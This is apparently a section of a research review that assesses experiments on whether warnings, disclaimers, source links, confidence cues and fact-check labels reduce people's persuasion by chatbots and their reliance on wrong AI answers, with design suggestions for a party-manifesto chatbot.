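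In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was the average of four attitude questions and a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. The warning reduced this outcome by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.89.

In the second study, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, though the interval just included zero. Another group read the general warning plus a sentence revealing which side the AI had been instructed to argue for, and the reduction was 3.50 points. Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference between the two versions, but the intervals were more than six points wide, so naming the side could still reduce attitude change by a further point or two.

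Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British experiment was in effect an independent test of the same idea, with another model and stronger wording. One group saw only the AI-generated label, while a third group saw a card saying "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The card also named the position the chatbot would defend, disclosed that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, and quoted part of its instructions. Attitudes in that group moved by 6.3 points, half as much as without a disclosure. After statistical smoothing, the estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues.

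These participants reported more counterarguing and felt about five points colder towards the chatbot, but they were not significantly angrier. They sent slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure (3.4 compared with 3.0), so they resisted the chatbot's arguments after hearing them rather than by ending the conversation early.

### Why half can also be two points

Orchinik and Rand's main result is that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1%, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. They also report that warnings reduced attitude change by an average of 2.06 points, and that people who saw no warning moved an average of 8.42 points. Dividing 2.06 by 8.42 gives a reduction of only 24%, which seems to contradict the main result.

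This is because each figure is a separate average with its own weights. For the 48.1%, Orchinik and Rand divided each warning's reduction in points on each topic by the movement in the matching control group, then pooled the 32 resulting percentages. For the 2.06 points, they pooled the reductions without dividing them.

This kind of pooling gives more weight to precise estimates. The housing study was far more precise when reductions are measured in points. It had about 500 people for each combination of warning and style of argument, while the other study had about 27 for each combination of its 15 topics and three groups. Going by the published standard errors, the housing study's overall estimate should get about nine times the weight, so the pooled estimate of 2.06 is close to the housing study's 1.81.

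The control groups moved by very different amounts on different topics, and the method weights estimates more evenly when they differ that much. Topics on which people moved a long way then pull the average up. The interval around 8.42 is very wide, from 0.50 to 16.34.

All three figures can be right at once, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a warning halves persuasion in two studies. Without the warning, people move 3 points in the first study and 14 in the second, so the warning removes 1.5 points and 7 points. If the first study gets 90% of the weight, the average reduction is 2.05 points. If the two studies count equally, the average movement without a warning is 8.5 points. Dividing 2.05 by 8.5 gives a reduction of 24%, even though the warning reduced persuasion by 50% in both studies.

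The 48% is thus the better estimate of the share of an AI's influence on a given topic that a warning removes, while the 24% doesn't describe any topic. The 2.06 shows how small the reduction can be on a topic where the AI had little influence to begin with.

The 48% figure could be too low or too high. The AI nearly always argued against the participant's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, whether or not they hear an argument in between. Some of the movement in the control groups was probably this drift, which no warning could have removed, so the warning may have removed more than 48% of the real persuasion. The figure could be too high because when a small control group happens to move a lot by chance, the percentage reduction looks larger and also gets more weight, which would raise the average.

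### Why some warnings work

Two other experiments warned people about a biased AI and found no clear benefit. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, had people write short essays with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favored one side, and the writers' attitudes shifted towards it. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the second experiment had 1,097 participants, who wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some read a warning about the bias before writing and others learned of it right afterwards, but neither group's attitudes shifted any less.

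The other experiment was commercial. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had frequent e-book readers choose a book from a catalog with a chatbot's help. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored" and instructed the chatbot to promote them. Without any disclosure, 61.2% of people picked a sponsored book. With a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted title, 55.5% did. The difference of 5.7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7, so the warning may have reduced the chatbot's influence a little, but by far less than half.

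| Warning | Setting | Cut in the AI's influence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated label ("expert AI model") | One written message | None detected | Gallegos and colleagues |
| AI-generated label | Conversation | None detected | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| Undirected bias notice | Conversation | None detected | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| Notice of bias against the reader's party | Conversation | 23% to 28% | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
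| Persuasion warning | Conversation | 48% | Orchinik and Rand |
| Persuasion warning with the AI's instructions | Conversation | About 50% | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| Bias warning | Autocomplete while writing | None detected | Williams-Ceci and colleagues |
| Sponsorship warning and labels | Choosing a book by chat | Small, not significant | Salvi and colleagues |

The difference between reading a text and having a conversation does not explain why labels fail. Gallegos and colleagues tested labels on a single text, while the warnings that worked came before conversations, so the chance to answer back could have explained why people resisted. But when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label and a persuasion warning with the same chatbot, only the persuasion warning made a difference.

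Whether people read the warning does not explain the difference either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept both cards on the screen for at least ten seconds, and nearly everyone remembered the label that had no effect. Close attention is therefore not enough to make a warning work, but it may well be necessary, because every warning that worked came just before the conversation, when participants could hardly miss it. None of these experiments tested a persuasion warning in small print under the text box, so the 48% figure does not predict how well one would work.

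The content of the warnings better explains which ones worked. Labels identify the author, which most chatbot users already know, while persuasion warnings give people a motive to watch for. A warning can work without naming a motive, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's successful notices said only that the training data leaned one way and that ChatGPT might reflect this "inadvertently". All the successful notices gave readers a definite reason to expect one-sided arguments. They were also more alarming than the ones that failed, and no experiment has separated the two factors. A calm statement of motive might therefore be less effective than the figures suggest, and a frightening disclaimer about errors might be more effective.

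This account also partly explains the exceptions. If a warning works by getting people to argue back, they need something to argue against. Someone accepting or ignoring suggested half-sentences while writing an essay is not debating anyone, and a reader choosing a novel has no position to defend. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might have to appear alongside the biased suggestions to have any effect. That seems plausible, but the team has not yet shown it.

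Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A warning about manipulation by AI makes the point of the study easy to guess, and few people want to look gullible. In the chatbot experiments, participants had stated their opinion only minutes earlier, so those who wanted to seem unmoved could simply repeat it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who studied autocomplete, made this much harder by collecting starting opinions weeks in advance, and their warning had no effect. That is a reason to doubt the other results, although autocomplete also differs from conversation in other ways.

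A wish to please the researchers could account for part of the 28% or the 48%, but probably not all of it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants argued more during the conversation, before anyone asked for their opinion again. Those who saw the undirected notice ignored it, although it also hinted at distrust.

### When the AI is right

DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot argued for what most academic economists believe, so the notice that cut persuasion by 28% made people less likely to give up misconceptions. Out of every 100 people who started with a misconception, about 12 fewer gave it up completely with the notice than without it.

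The notice could not have helped anyone tell sound arguments from unsound ones, because Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left while Democrats read that the same model leaned right. Both groups resisted the model to a similar degree. Their resistance was a stronger form of the general doubt that a poor disclaimer produces.

DiGiuseppe and Robison accept most of this. They designed the notices to imitate politicians' attacks on AI, such as the complaint that it is "woke", and did not present them as protection for users. They conclude that an AI's power to persuade depends partly on whether people think it is neutral. Suspicion that makes a fact-checking chatbot less persuasive would do the same to one that spreads falsehoods. They worry that if such attacks succeed, the benefits of AI "may be unevenly distributed across the political spectrum".

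Some of the misconceptions may also not have been clear-cut. The claim that tax cuts pay for themselves is highly testable by the standards of economics. But another item was the claim that buying American-made products keeps money and jobs in the country and makes it wealthier, and a person might keep agreeing with that out of concern for factory towns. The researchers also relied on ChatGPT to determine the economists' consensus. So some of the resistance may have been reasonable, though probably not all of it.

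Orchinik and Rand raise the same problem about their own warning and offer two partial answers. General trust in AI hardly fell, which they take as a sign that the warning was at least somewhat targeted. Their topics were also political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so people who kept their views were not necessarily wrong. They leave to future research the question of whether such warnings weaken persuasion for good causes.

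The point about trust doesn't help much, because people can keep trusting AI in general while discounting everything one chatbot tells them, including its true claims. The point about the topics is better, but it also limits what the experiment can show. On a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage, being less persuaded doesn't make people more or less accurate. The warning there helps people make up their own minds with less steering, which is worth something but is different from helping them tell true claims from false ones.

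Rauchfleisch and Jungherr discuss the drawback of openly using chatbots to inform people. Participants who saw the full disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for the campaign. A health ministry that was honest about its chatbot's purpose could face some of the same reaction, even if everything the chatbot told people was true.

Labels that merely identify an AI may have a small drawback of this kind too, but the evidence conflicts. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Belief in the theories fell further among those who thought they were talking to a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite another study by Boissin and colleagues in which it made little difference whether people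 thought their partner was a human or an AI.

None of the warning experiments described here tested true and false claims side by side, as Guay and colleagues advised, so they can't show whether a warning weakens a chatbot's false arguments more than its true ones.

### After the conversation

All of these experiments measured the effect of a warning in the same session, so nobody knows how long the protection lasts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier studies in which the attitude change produced by chatbots persisted for weeks. A warning that halves the attitude change on the day might still halve it a month later, or people might remember the arguments but forget why they distrusted them, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also mention the risk of habituation, which they could not test because each participant saw the warning in only one session.

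It is also unclear whether a warning that changes opinions would change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no correlation between an AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior. In one of its studies, supplying information was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get people to sign a petition. Warnings seem to work by making people argue with what the chatbot tells them, which could have no effect on whatever gets people to sign.

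The warning experiments provide little evidence on behavior. Orchinik and Rand included a donation but averaged it with four attitude questions. Salvi and colleagues had participants choose a book that they would actually receive, and the warning made no significant difference to that choice.

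## Experiments on factual answers from AI

In most experiments, telling people that an AI can make mistakes has not measurably changed how they treat its factual answers. But few researchers have tested such a disclaimer, and most of their experiments could not show whether it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Cues attached to a particular answer, such as links to sources, have had better results. Hardly any of this research is about politics. Participants diagnosed patients, solved logic puzzles, estimated the number of beans in a jar and read about sunscreen, so the results apply to voters only where a voter's situation is similar.

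### The standard disclaimer

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the notice that ChatGPT displays. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the researchers showed feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other. For a random group, the feedback came with a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Every student could then change the diagnosis.

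Students switched to the AI's diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it. The conclusion in the paper's title is too strong for these data, because the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. The notice could have lowered the switching rate from 15.3% to about 8% or raised it to about 32%.

The students also relied little on ChatGPT's advice, which left little reliance for a disclaimer to reduce. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.15, half the usual figure in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already had so little trust in ChatGPT's diagnoses that a warning could not lower it further. The cases may also have contributed, since each one fitted both diagnoses and gave students little reason to switch. Medical students don't always resist an AI's advice. In *Impact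 of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026), Teng, Tan and colleagues report a trial with 111 novices in which misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement. Voters probably rely on chatbots much more than Kıyak's students did, so a disclaimer could reduce their reliance by more.

The trial could not test discernment, because the cases had no clear right answer and the AI always disagreed with the student. The notice may still have affected people. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059). If that difference is real, the notice led some students to argue back, as persuasion warnings do, without changing their decisions.

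In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues studied people's opinions of a chatbot rather than their decisions. In October 2023, they showed 508 people in Germany a conversation in which a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half the participants first read a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. The estimated drops were about 0.14 and 0.12 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided in advance that effects below about 0.3 were too small to matter.

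The disclaimer lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant change that Greussing and colleagues overlook when they conclude that it did not affect these perceptions "at all". People's existing attitudes towards chatbots were far more closely related to their ratings than the disclaimer was. Inattention does not fully explain the weak effect. Although 55% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered being informed about the chatbot's data sources, excluding them did not change the results much.

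Everything ChatAI told these participants was correct, so the experiment can't distinguish a useless disclaimer from an ideal one that makes people doubt only wrong answers.

### When half the advice is wrong

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) deliberately gave 400 American participants a roughly equal mix of good and bad advice from GPT-4o. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They first answered on their own, then read the advice and answered again, with a small bonus for being right.

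One group saw the advice alone. A second saw a disclaimer after each piece of advice, telling them to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" because the AI might not know their full context. A third saw the advice with red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

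The table shows what people did on the LSAT questions when the AI disagreed with their first answer. The last two columns show sensitivity and response bias, calculated from the published rates. Higher sensitivity means better discernment, and higher response bias means more caution about all advice.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
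|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Surprisingly, the disclaimer worked best overall. People who saw it followed less wrong advice and, if anything, slightly more correct advice. Highlighting and implied answers reduced the use of wrong advice by more, but people also followed correct advice less often, though this decline could be due to chance.

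Bo and colleagues judged each method by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), and no other method produced a significant improvement. However, the ratio also rises when people become more cautious, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If people with a sensitivity of 0.26 grew cautious enough to follow only 38% of wrong advice, they would follow about 48% of right advice, and the ratio would rise to 1.27. Highlighting reached 1.35, so caution alone could account for more than half of its apparent improvement. The disclaimer's result doesn't have this problem, because sensitivity rose while caution barely changed.

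The disclaimer's success may still be luck. It rests on two logic questions and about 100 people per group. Across the two tasks, the researchers compared the ratio with the plain advice's ratio 12 times. Only this comparison was significant, and one significant result in 12 could easily arise by chance.

In the jar task, the disclaimer made people more cautious about following the advice, but no better at telling when it would help. People counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. The disclaimer lowered the rate of following from 80% to 74% when the advice would have improved their estimate, and from 61% to 53% when it would not. Sensitivity, which measures how well people told the two cases apart, was 0.56 without the disclaimer and 0.57 with it.

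Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of accepting advice. Another possible reason is that the tasks differed in how much people could check. The researchers asked people not to consult outside sources, so the only way to follow the instruction to verify was to think again about what was on the screen. An LSAT question contains everything needed to work out the answer, but a photograph of a jar with most of its beans hidden offers much less to check. If this is right, a disclaimer helps when the material for checking is already in front of the reader. It would then help more when a chatbot quotes the manifesto passage behind its summary than when it gives a registration deadline with no supporting text.

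People saw this disclaimer at most four times, directly after the advice. Bo and colleagues warn that habituation might weaken it over longer use.

### Less trust, same behavior

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller explanation of AI's risks than the usual short disclaimer, in a study of health information with 500 American adults. A comparison group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models with an example conversation and a note on what the AI got wrong. Readers had to rate how important each risk was before moving on. Some cards covered general risks and others health risks, and some groups also read about how language models produce such errors.

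The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones, but explaining how the errors arise made no clear difference. Confidence in deciding when to use a language model for health questions stayed about the same (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without), although Zhou and colleagues had expected it to rise.

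Zhou and colleagues treat the flat confidence scores as a shortcoming of the cards, but this is debatable. In the comparison group, the people who knew least about AI were the most confident in their own judgment, so lower confidence would be an improvement for them. The study found some evidence that the cards moved these people closer to those who knew more, though it measured knowledge with only two questions. Every group saw a warning, so the experiment can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has an effect of its own. It also didn't record whether anyone relied on a right or wrong answer.

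The participants' written comments are more useful for designing a warning. Many wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One thought that the unreliability "seems to make it useless or require a structured way of using it". Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they included advice on how to respond.

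People may not act on their doubts about an AI's answer even when they can check every sentence. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source documents. It marks claims that have no support and lists relevant claims from the sources that the answer left out. The second feature is unusual and would help when an answer gives an incomplete list of candidates.

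Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary interface with source links for another. In each task, they edited an AI-written text of about 300 words on papers about Mars exploration. They trusted the model less after using PaperTrail (3.68 on a seven-point scale) than after using the ordinary interface (4.22). But they kept about as much of the AI's text with PaperTrail (0.75 on a scale where 1 means no edits) as with the ordinary interface (0.73).

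Over half the participants blamed a lack of time. The researchers had advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each task, the system was slow, and participants found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary interface. One said they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Voters looking up a party's position over breakfast have even less time and are not professional researchers.

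The editing score is also a crude measure of reliance. Someone who fixed the one serious error in a text by changing a single number would score close to 1, about the same as someone who checked nothing. PaperTrail may therefore have improved the edits without increasing their number. The experiment does show that lower trust need not lead people to rewrite more. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar split between trust and reliance in an experiment by Spearing and colleagues on AI-generated misinformation.

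### Cues attached to an answer

Source links have the best evidence for improving discernment. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance with real chatbots, so they could control whether each answer was right, came with an explanation and included links to sources. Each participant saw all the combinations.

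Links made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. If links had only made answers look authoritative, reliance on wrong answers should have risen too, so at least some participants must have used what the sources contained. Kim and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on the quality of those sources. A link to a site that repeats the chatbot's error, like the one ChatGPT cited for Burke County, would lead people to rely more on the wrong answer.

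Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the answer was right, explanations raised reliance more than links did, which makes them attractive to an operator who measures only satisfaction or only correct cases. People who saw an explanation or links also felt more confident and were less inclined to ask a follow-up question. A disclaimer under a long, well-argued answer therefore has to counteract the reliance that the answer encourages.

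Explanations generally made people rely more on an answer, but when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less than when they saw no explanation. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of links, because the contradictions arose by accident in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three may have been less convincing for other reasons. An operator can't plant contradictions in wrong answers, but it could have the model answer the same question several times and tell the user when the answers disagree. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

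Another kind of cue is wording that matches the model's confidence in its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, calculated this confidence from the probabilities that a model gave to its possible answers. The 301 participants in their experiments read a model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right. With the models' normal explanations, participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' confidence scores did.

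The researchers then had the models write explanations in three lengths that opened by expressing low, medium or high certainty. When the stated certainty matched the model's actual confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

This is a real gain in discernment, but it would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. A political chatbot that is right 90% of the time and nearly always confident would express doubt less often.

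The cue's accuracy is also limited by that of the confidence score behind it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well such scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. On realistic factual questions, the results mostly fall between 70% and 85%. In one of the paper's examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

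Confidence scores may be particularly unreliable for election facts that have changed. If a model's training data predates a candidate's withdrawal, nothing in that data would lower the model's confidence score for the old candidate list. Wording based on that score would then present the outdated list as certain, which is worse than a plain disclaimer.

The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested has a related problem. It marks words that were hard for the model to predict, but a word in a true claim can be hard to predict because several other phrasings would work as well. The researchers did not tell participants how the highlighting worked. The highlighting lowered participants' ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness and took longer to use, without clearly improving discernment. Highlighting has reduced overreliance in other experiments, so it may still help if it marks doubtful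 claims instead of unpredictable words.

An older approach tells people in advance where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, published in 2023, in which people worked with AI systems on tasks in three domains. Short descriptions of the systems' typical failures helped people notice errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. Like a disclaimer, such a description stays the same for every answer, but it also gives users a reason to doubt some answers more than others, as an answer-level cue does.

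A description like this would suit election tools, whose errors are concentrated in known areas such as Spanish-language questions and recently changed candidate lists. But it goes out of date as models change, so an operator would have to test its tool regularly and update the warning.

### Who checks an answer

Most people who use a chatbot can also search the web, and operators sometimes treat this as a safeguard. *The Decision to Verify* tests how much it helps. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose initial answer was right for half the questions. A button beside the chatbot opened a web search for the question, and participants could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

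Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted at least one website other than an AI tool on every question and 63 did so on none, so most people checked either everything or nothing. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether people went to other websites.

People checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but that judgment was a poor guide. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, which made them more accurate when the answer was wrong and less accurate when it was right. People also agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when its tone was warm and it used emojis.

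Visiting more AI tools made people measurably more accurate, but visiting more ordinary websites did not. The researchers had deliberately picked questions on which online sources conflict, and they took the wrong options from misleading search results. The finding should not discourage anyone from looking up a polling place or a deadline, which an official election website can usually settle at once. People also chose when to search, and they may have searched most when they were already struggling, which would hide some of the benefit.

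### How far the evidence reaches

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings have "the weakest and most mixed effects" of the methods they examined. Source links and other cues that make checking easier worked better, as did information about where an AI tends to fail. The reviewers also note that the company displaying the disclaimer usually advertises the tool as reliable, which may offset some of the doubt the disclaimer raises.

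The conclusion is reasonable, but only three of the 18 studies tested a general warning: those by Kıyak and colleagues, Bo and colleagues, and Spearing and colleagues. Blanchard and colleagues also summarize Bo's experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior. That summary does not fit the results well, because Bo and colleagues did not measure awareness of errors, and their disclaimer improved behavior on the LSAT questions.

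A more basic gap is that few studies in the review examined skepticism or verification, and none of those tested a general warning. The three studies that tested one recorded only reliance. The experiments by Greussing and by Zhou, which the review does not include, measured opinions. The standard disclaimer tells people to check important information, but none of these five experiments shows whether it gets them to do so.

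That gap matters most for voting logistics, where a disclaimer could be worthwhile even if it prompted only a few people to check. The experiments do not rule this out, but they show that a general disclaimer does little to help people who can't or won't look elsewhere. Most of these people should be no better off when the subject is an election.

Other findings are less certain to apply to politics. Bo and Kıyak had people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which few chatbot users do. People also care more about their party than about neutral topics such as sunscreen. They might use a disclaimer to dismiss facts they dislike while accepting the ones that suit them, and an experiment on neutral facts would not show this. Source links are the cue most likely to remain useful, because they make answers easier to check on any subject.

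### A disclaimer for a manifesto chatbot

A manifesto chatbot such as wahl.chat has an advantage over a general chatbot because its files already contain the text needed to check each answer. The evidence favors moving most of the warning out of the small print and into the answers.

The tool would show the manifesto passage behind each claim about a party, without requiring a click, and link to the full page. Next to the passage, it could give a specific instruction, such as "Compare this summary with the party's own words below." Voters would then be in roughly the same position as the participants given LSAT questions, who had the material in front of them when the disclaimer told them to verify. One or two passages would be enough. PaperTrail's users found a full breakdown of claims cluttered, and a voter comparing six parties would give up sooner.

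When the tool finds no relevant passage, it should first tell the user, "We found nothing about this in the party's manifesto." Blanchard and colleagues count explicit statements of missing data among the cues that have changed behavior. They doubt that organizations' tools would provide such statements unprompted, but a tool that searches a fixed set of documents can do so fairly easily. The wording should describe the search, not the manifesto, since the tool may have missed a passage.

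A standing disclaimer would still be useful if it described the tool's actual weak points, such as "This assistant makes most of its mistakes when a manifesto is vague or when two parties use similar wording." The operator would need to test the tool before making this claim and update the disclaimer when the model changes. Answers should be short and plain in tone, because long explanations and a warm manner both make wrong answers more convincing.

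Nobody has tested this combination, and the quotations could backfire. A real passage quoted out of context may persuade a voter that a wrong summary is right, and voters may take the mere presence of a quotation as proof. The operator could test for this by giving volunteers a mix of correct and deliberately wrong summaries, with and without the new design, and recording which summaries they doubt, which passages they read and which summaries they end up believing.

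## Experiments on labels for news, images and video

Researchers tested warnings about false news for several years before chatbots became popular. They found that a label on a particular false headline reduces belief in it more than a general warning does, and that a general warning also makes people doubt true headlines. Chatbot operators can't simply copy the specific labels, because fact-checkers apply them to headlines they know to be false, and operators rarely know which of a chatbot's answers are wrong.

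### General warnings and labels on single headlines

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) compared general warnings with fact-check tags. In May 2017, 2,561 Americans rated the accuracy of nine political headlines that looked like Facebook posts. Three headlines were true, three were false and favored Donald Trump, and three were false and against him. Some participants first read a general warning about misleading articles, with tips for spotting them. Some also saw a tag under four of the six false headlines. The tag cited two fact-checking organizations and read either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact".

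The table shows how much each warning changed ratings on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). For the tags, the first column covers only false headlines that had a tag.

| Warning | Change for false headlines | Change for true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tag | −0.24 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| "Rated false" tag | −0.34 | +0.03 (not significant) |

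When false headlines carried no warning, people judged them at least somewhat accurate 29% of the time. A "Disputed" tag lowered this to 19%, and a "Rated false" tag lowered it to 16%.

The general warning lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as belief in false ones, so it made people more cautious without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones. The effect was small, but this kind of effect makes a disclaimer hard to justify when most of an AI tool's answers are right. Clayton and colleagues compare it to a finding that eyewitnesses who are warned about misinformation overcorrect and recognize fewer true details.

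The general warning had almost no effect on belief in true headlines when people also saw tags. Among those who saw "Rated false" tags, it changed belief by about +0.02, compared with −0.12 among those who saw no tags. The tags may have given people specific headlines to doubt, making them less suspicious of the rest. If so, a chatbot's disclaimer would do less to reduce belief in its correct answers if the tool also marked its doubtful ones. This evidence is tentative because it comes from a single result that the researchers had not predicted.

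A cue on a chatbot's answer will probably have less effect than these tags. "Rated false" means that somebody has checked the claim and found it wrong. A chatbot can usually say only that an answer may be wrong, which is closer to "Disputed". Blanchar and Norris (2024) cite a review by Martel and Rand, which found that such tags have fairly small effects that depend on how precise the tag is.

The setting also differs. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, people usually use a chatbot to get something done, not to judge whether a claim is true. Clayton's participants had to rate the accuracy of every headline, which would make almost anyone more careful.

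### People who distrust fact-checkers

Martel and Rand have studied whether labels fail with the people who need them most when those people think fact-checkers are biased. *Labeling AI-generated media online* summarizes earlier research in which fact-check labels generally reduced belief and sharing, even among people predisposed to dismiss the labels as biased.

Clayton's results are similar. People who approved of Trump trusted fact-checkers less than other participants did, by about half a point on a four-point scale. But "Rated false" tags on pro-Trump stories lowered their belief in those stories by about 0.38 points, almost exactly as much as they lowered other people's. The tags had less effect on Trump's supporters when the story was against him, perhaps because they already doubted such stories.

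Most of these headlines were probably new to the participants, as Clayton and colleagues acknowledge. A tag may be much less effective against a claim that people have heard for years and care about. Distrust of the labeler matters less for a chatbot's own disclaimer, because the company that issues the warning also supplies the answers. Someone who distrusts OpenAI has a reason to ignore a fact-check from the company, but not its admission that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

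### When a missing label looks like approval

Labeling some false items can make the unlabeled ones more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, explain this with a model of a reader who updates beliefs rationally. The reader doesn't know whether an unlabeled headline passed a check or was never checked. Because it may have passed, the missing label is weak evidence that the headline is true, and the reader should believe it a little more.

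A 2017 experiment with 5,271 Americans tested how "Disputed" tags affect belief in false headlines. The control group rated 12 true and 12 false headlines without tags. The other group rated the same headlines, with the tag on six of the false ones. The control group rated false headlines as accurate 22.0% of the time. In the other group, the rate was 18.7% for tagged false headlines and 22.9% for untagged ones. When the researchers asked some of that group what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

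Both effects were larger in a second study, in which 1,568 people said whether they would share each headline. The researchers stamped "FALSE" in red across 12 of the 16 false headlines. Willingness to share fell from 29.8% to 16.1% for the stamped headlines and rose to 36.2% for the four unstamped false ones.

Pennycook and colleagues warn that labels could do more harm than good if they cover fewer than about a third of false headlines. If a label reduces belief by W and a missing label raises it by U, the two effects balance when labels cover a share U / (U + W) of false items. That share is about 26% using the main estimates from the first study and about 32% using the sharing figures from the second. The threshold may be lower when labels are rare, because readers who know that fact-checkers miss most headlines have little reason to believe a headline more when it has no label.

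Other experiments have not clearly confirmed the effect. Clayton's estimates for untagged false headlines were similar in size to those of Pennycook's team, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The same thing could happen if a chatbot put a warning on only some of its answers. Suppose that 13.9% of answers are wrong, as in Dewey Digital's sample on voting logistics, and that the chatbot flags 30% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. It would flag 42 of 1,000 answers, and 97 of the other 958 (10.2%) would still be wrong. Users would be right to trust unflagged answers slightly more than before, but they could end up trusting them far too much. A user who assumes that the flags catch 80% of errors would expect only about 3% of unflagged answers to be wrong.

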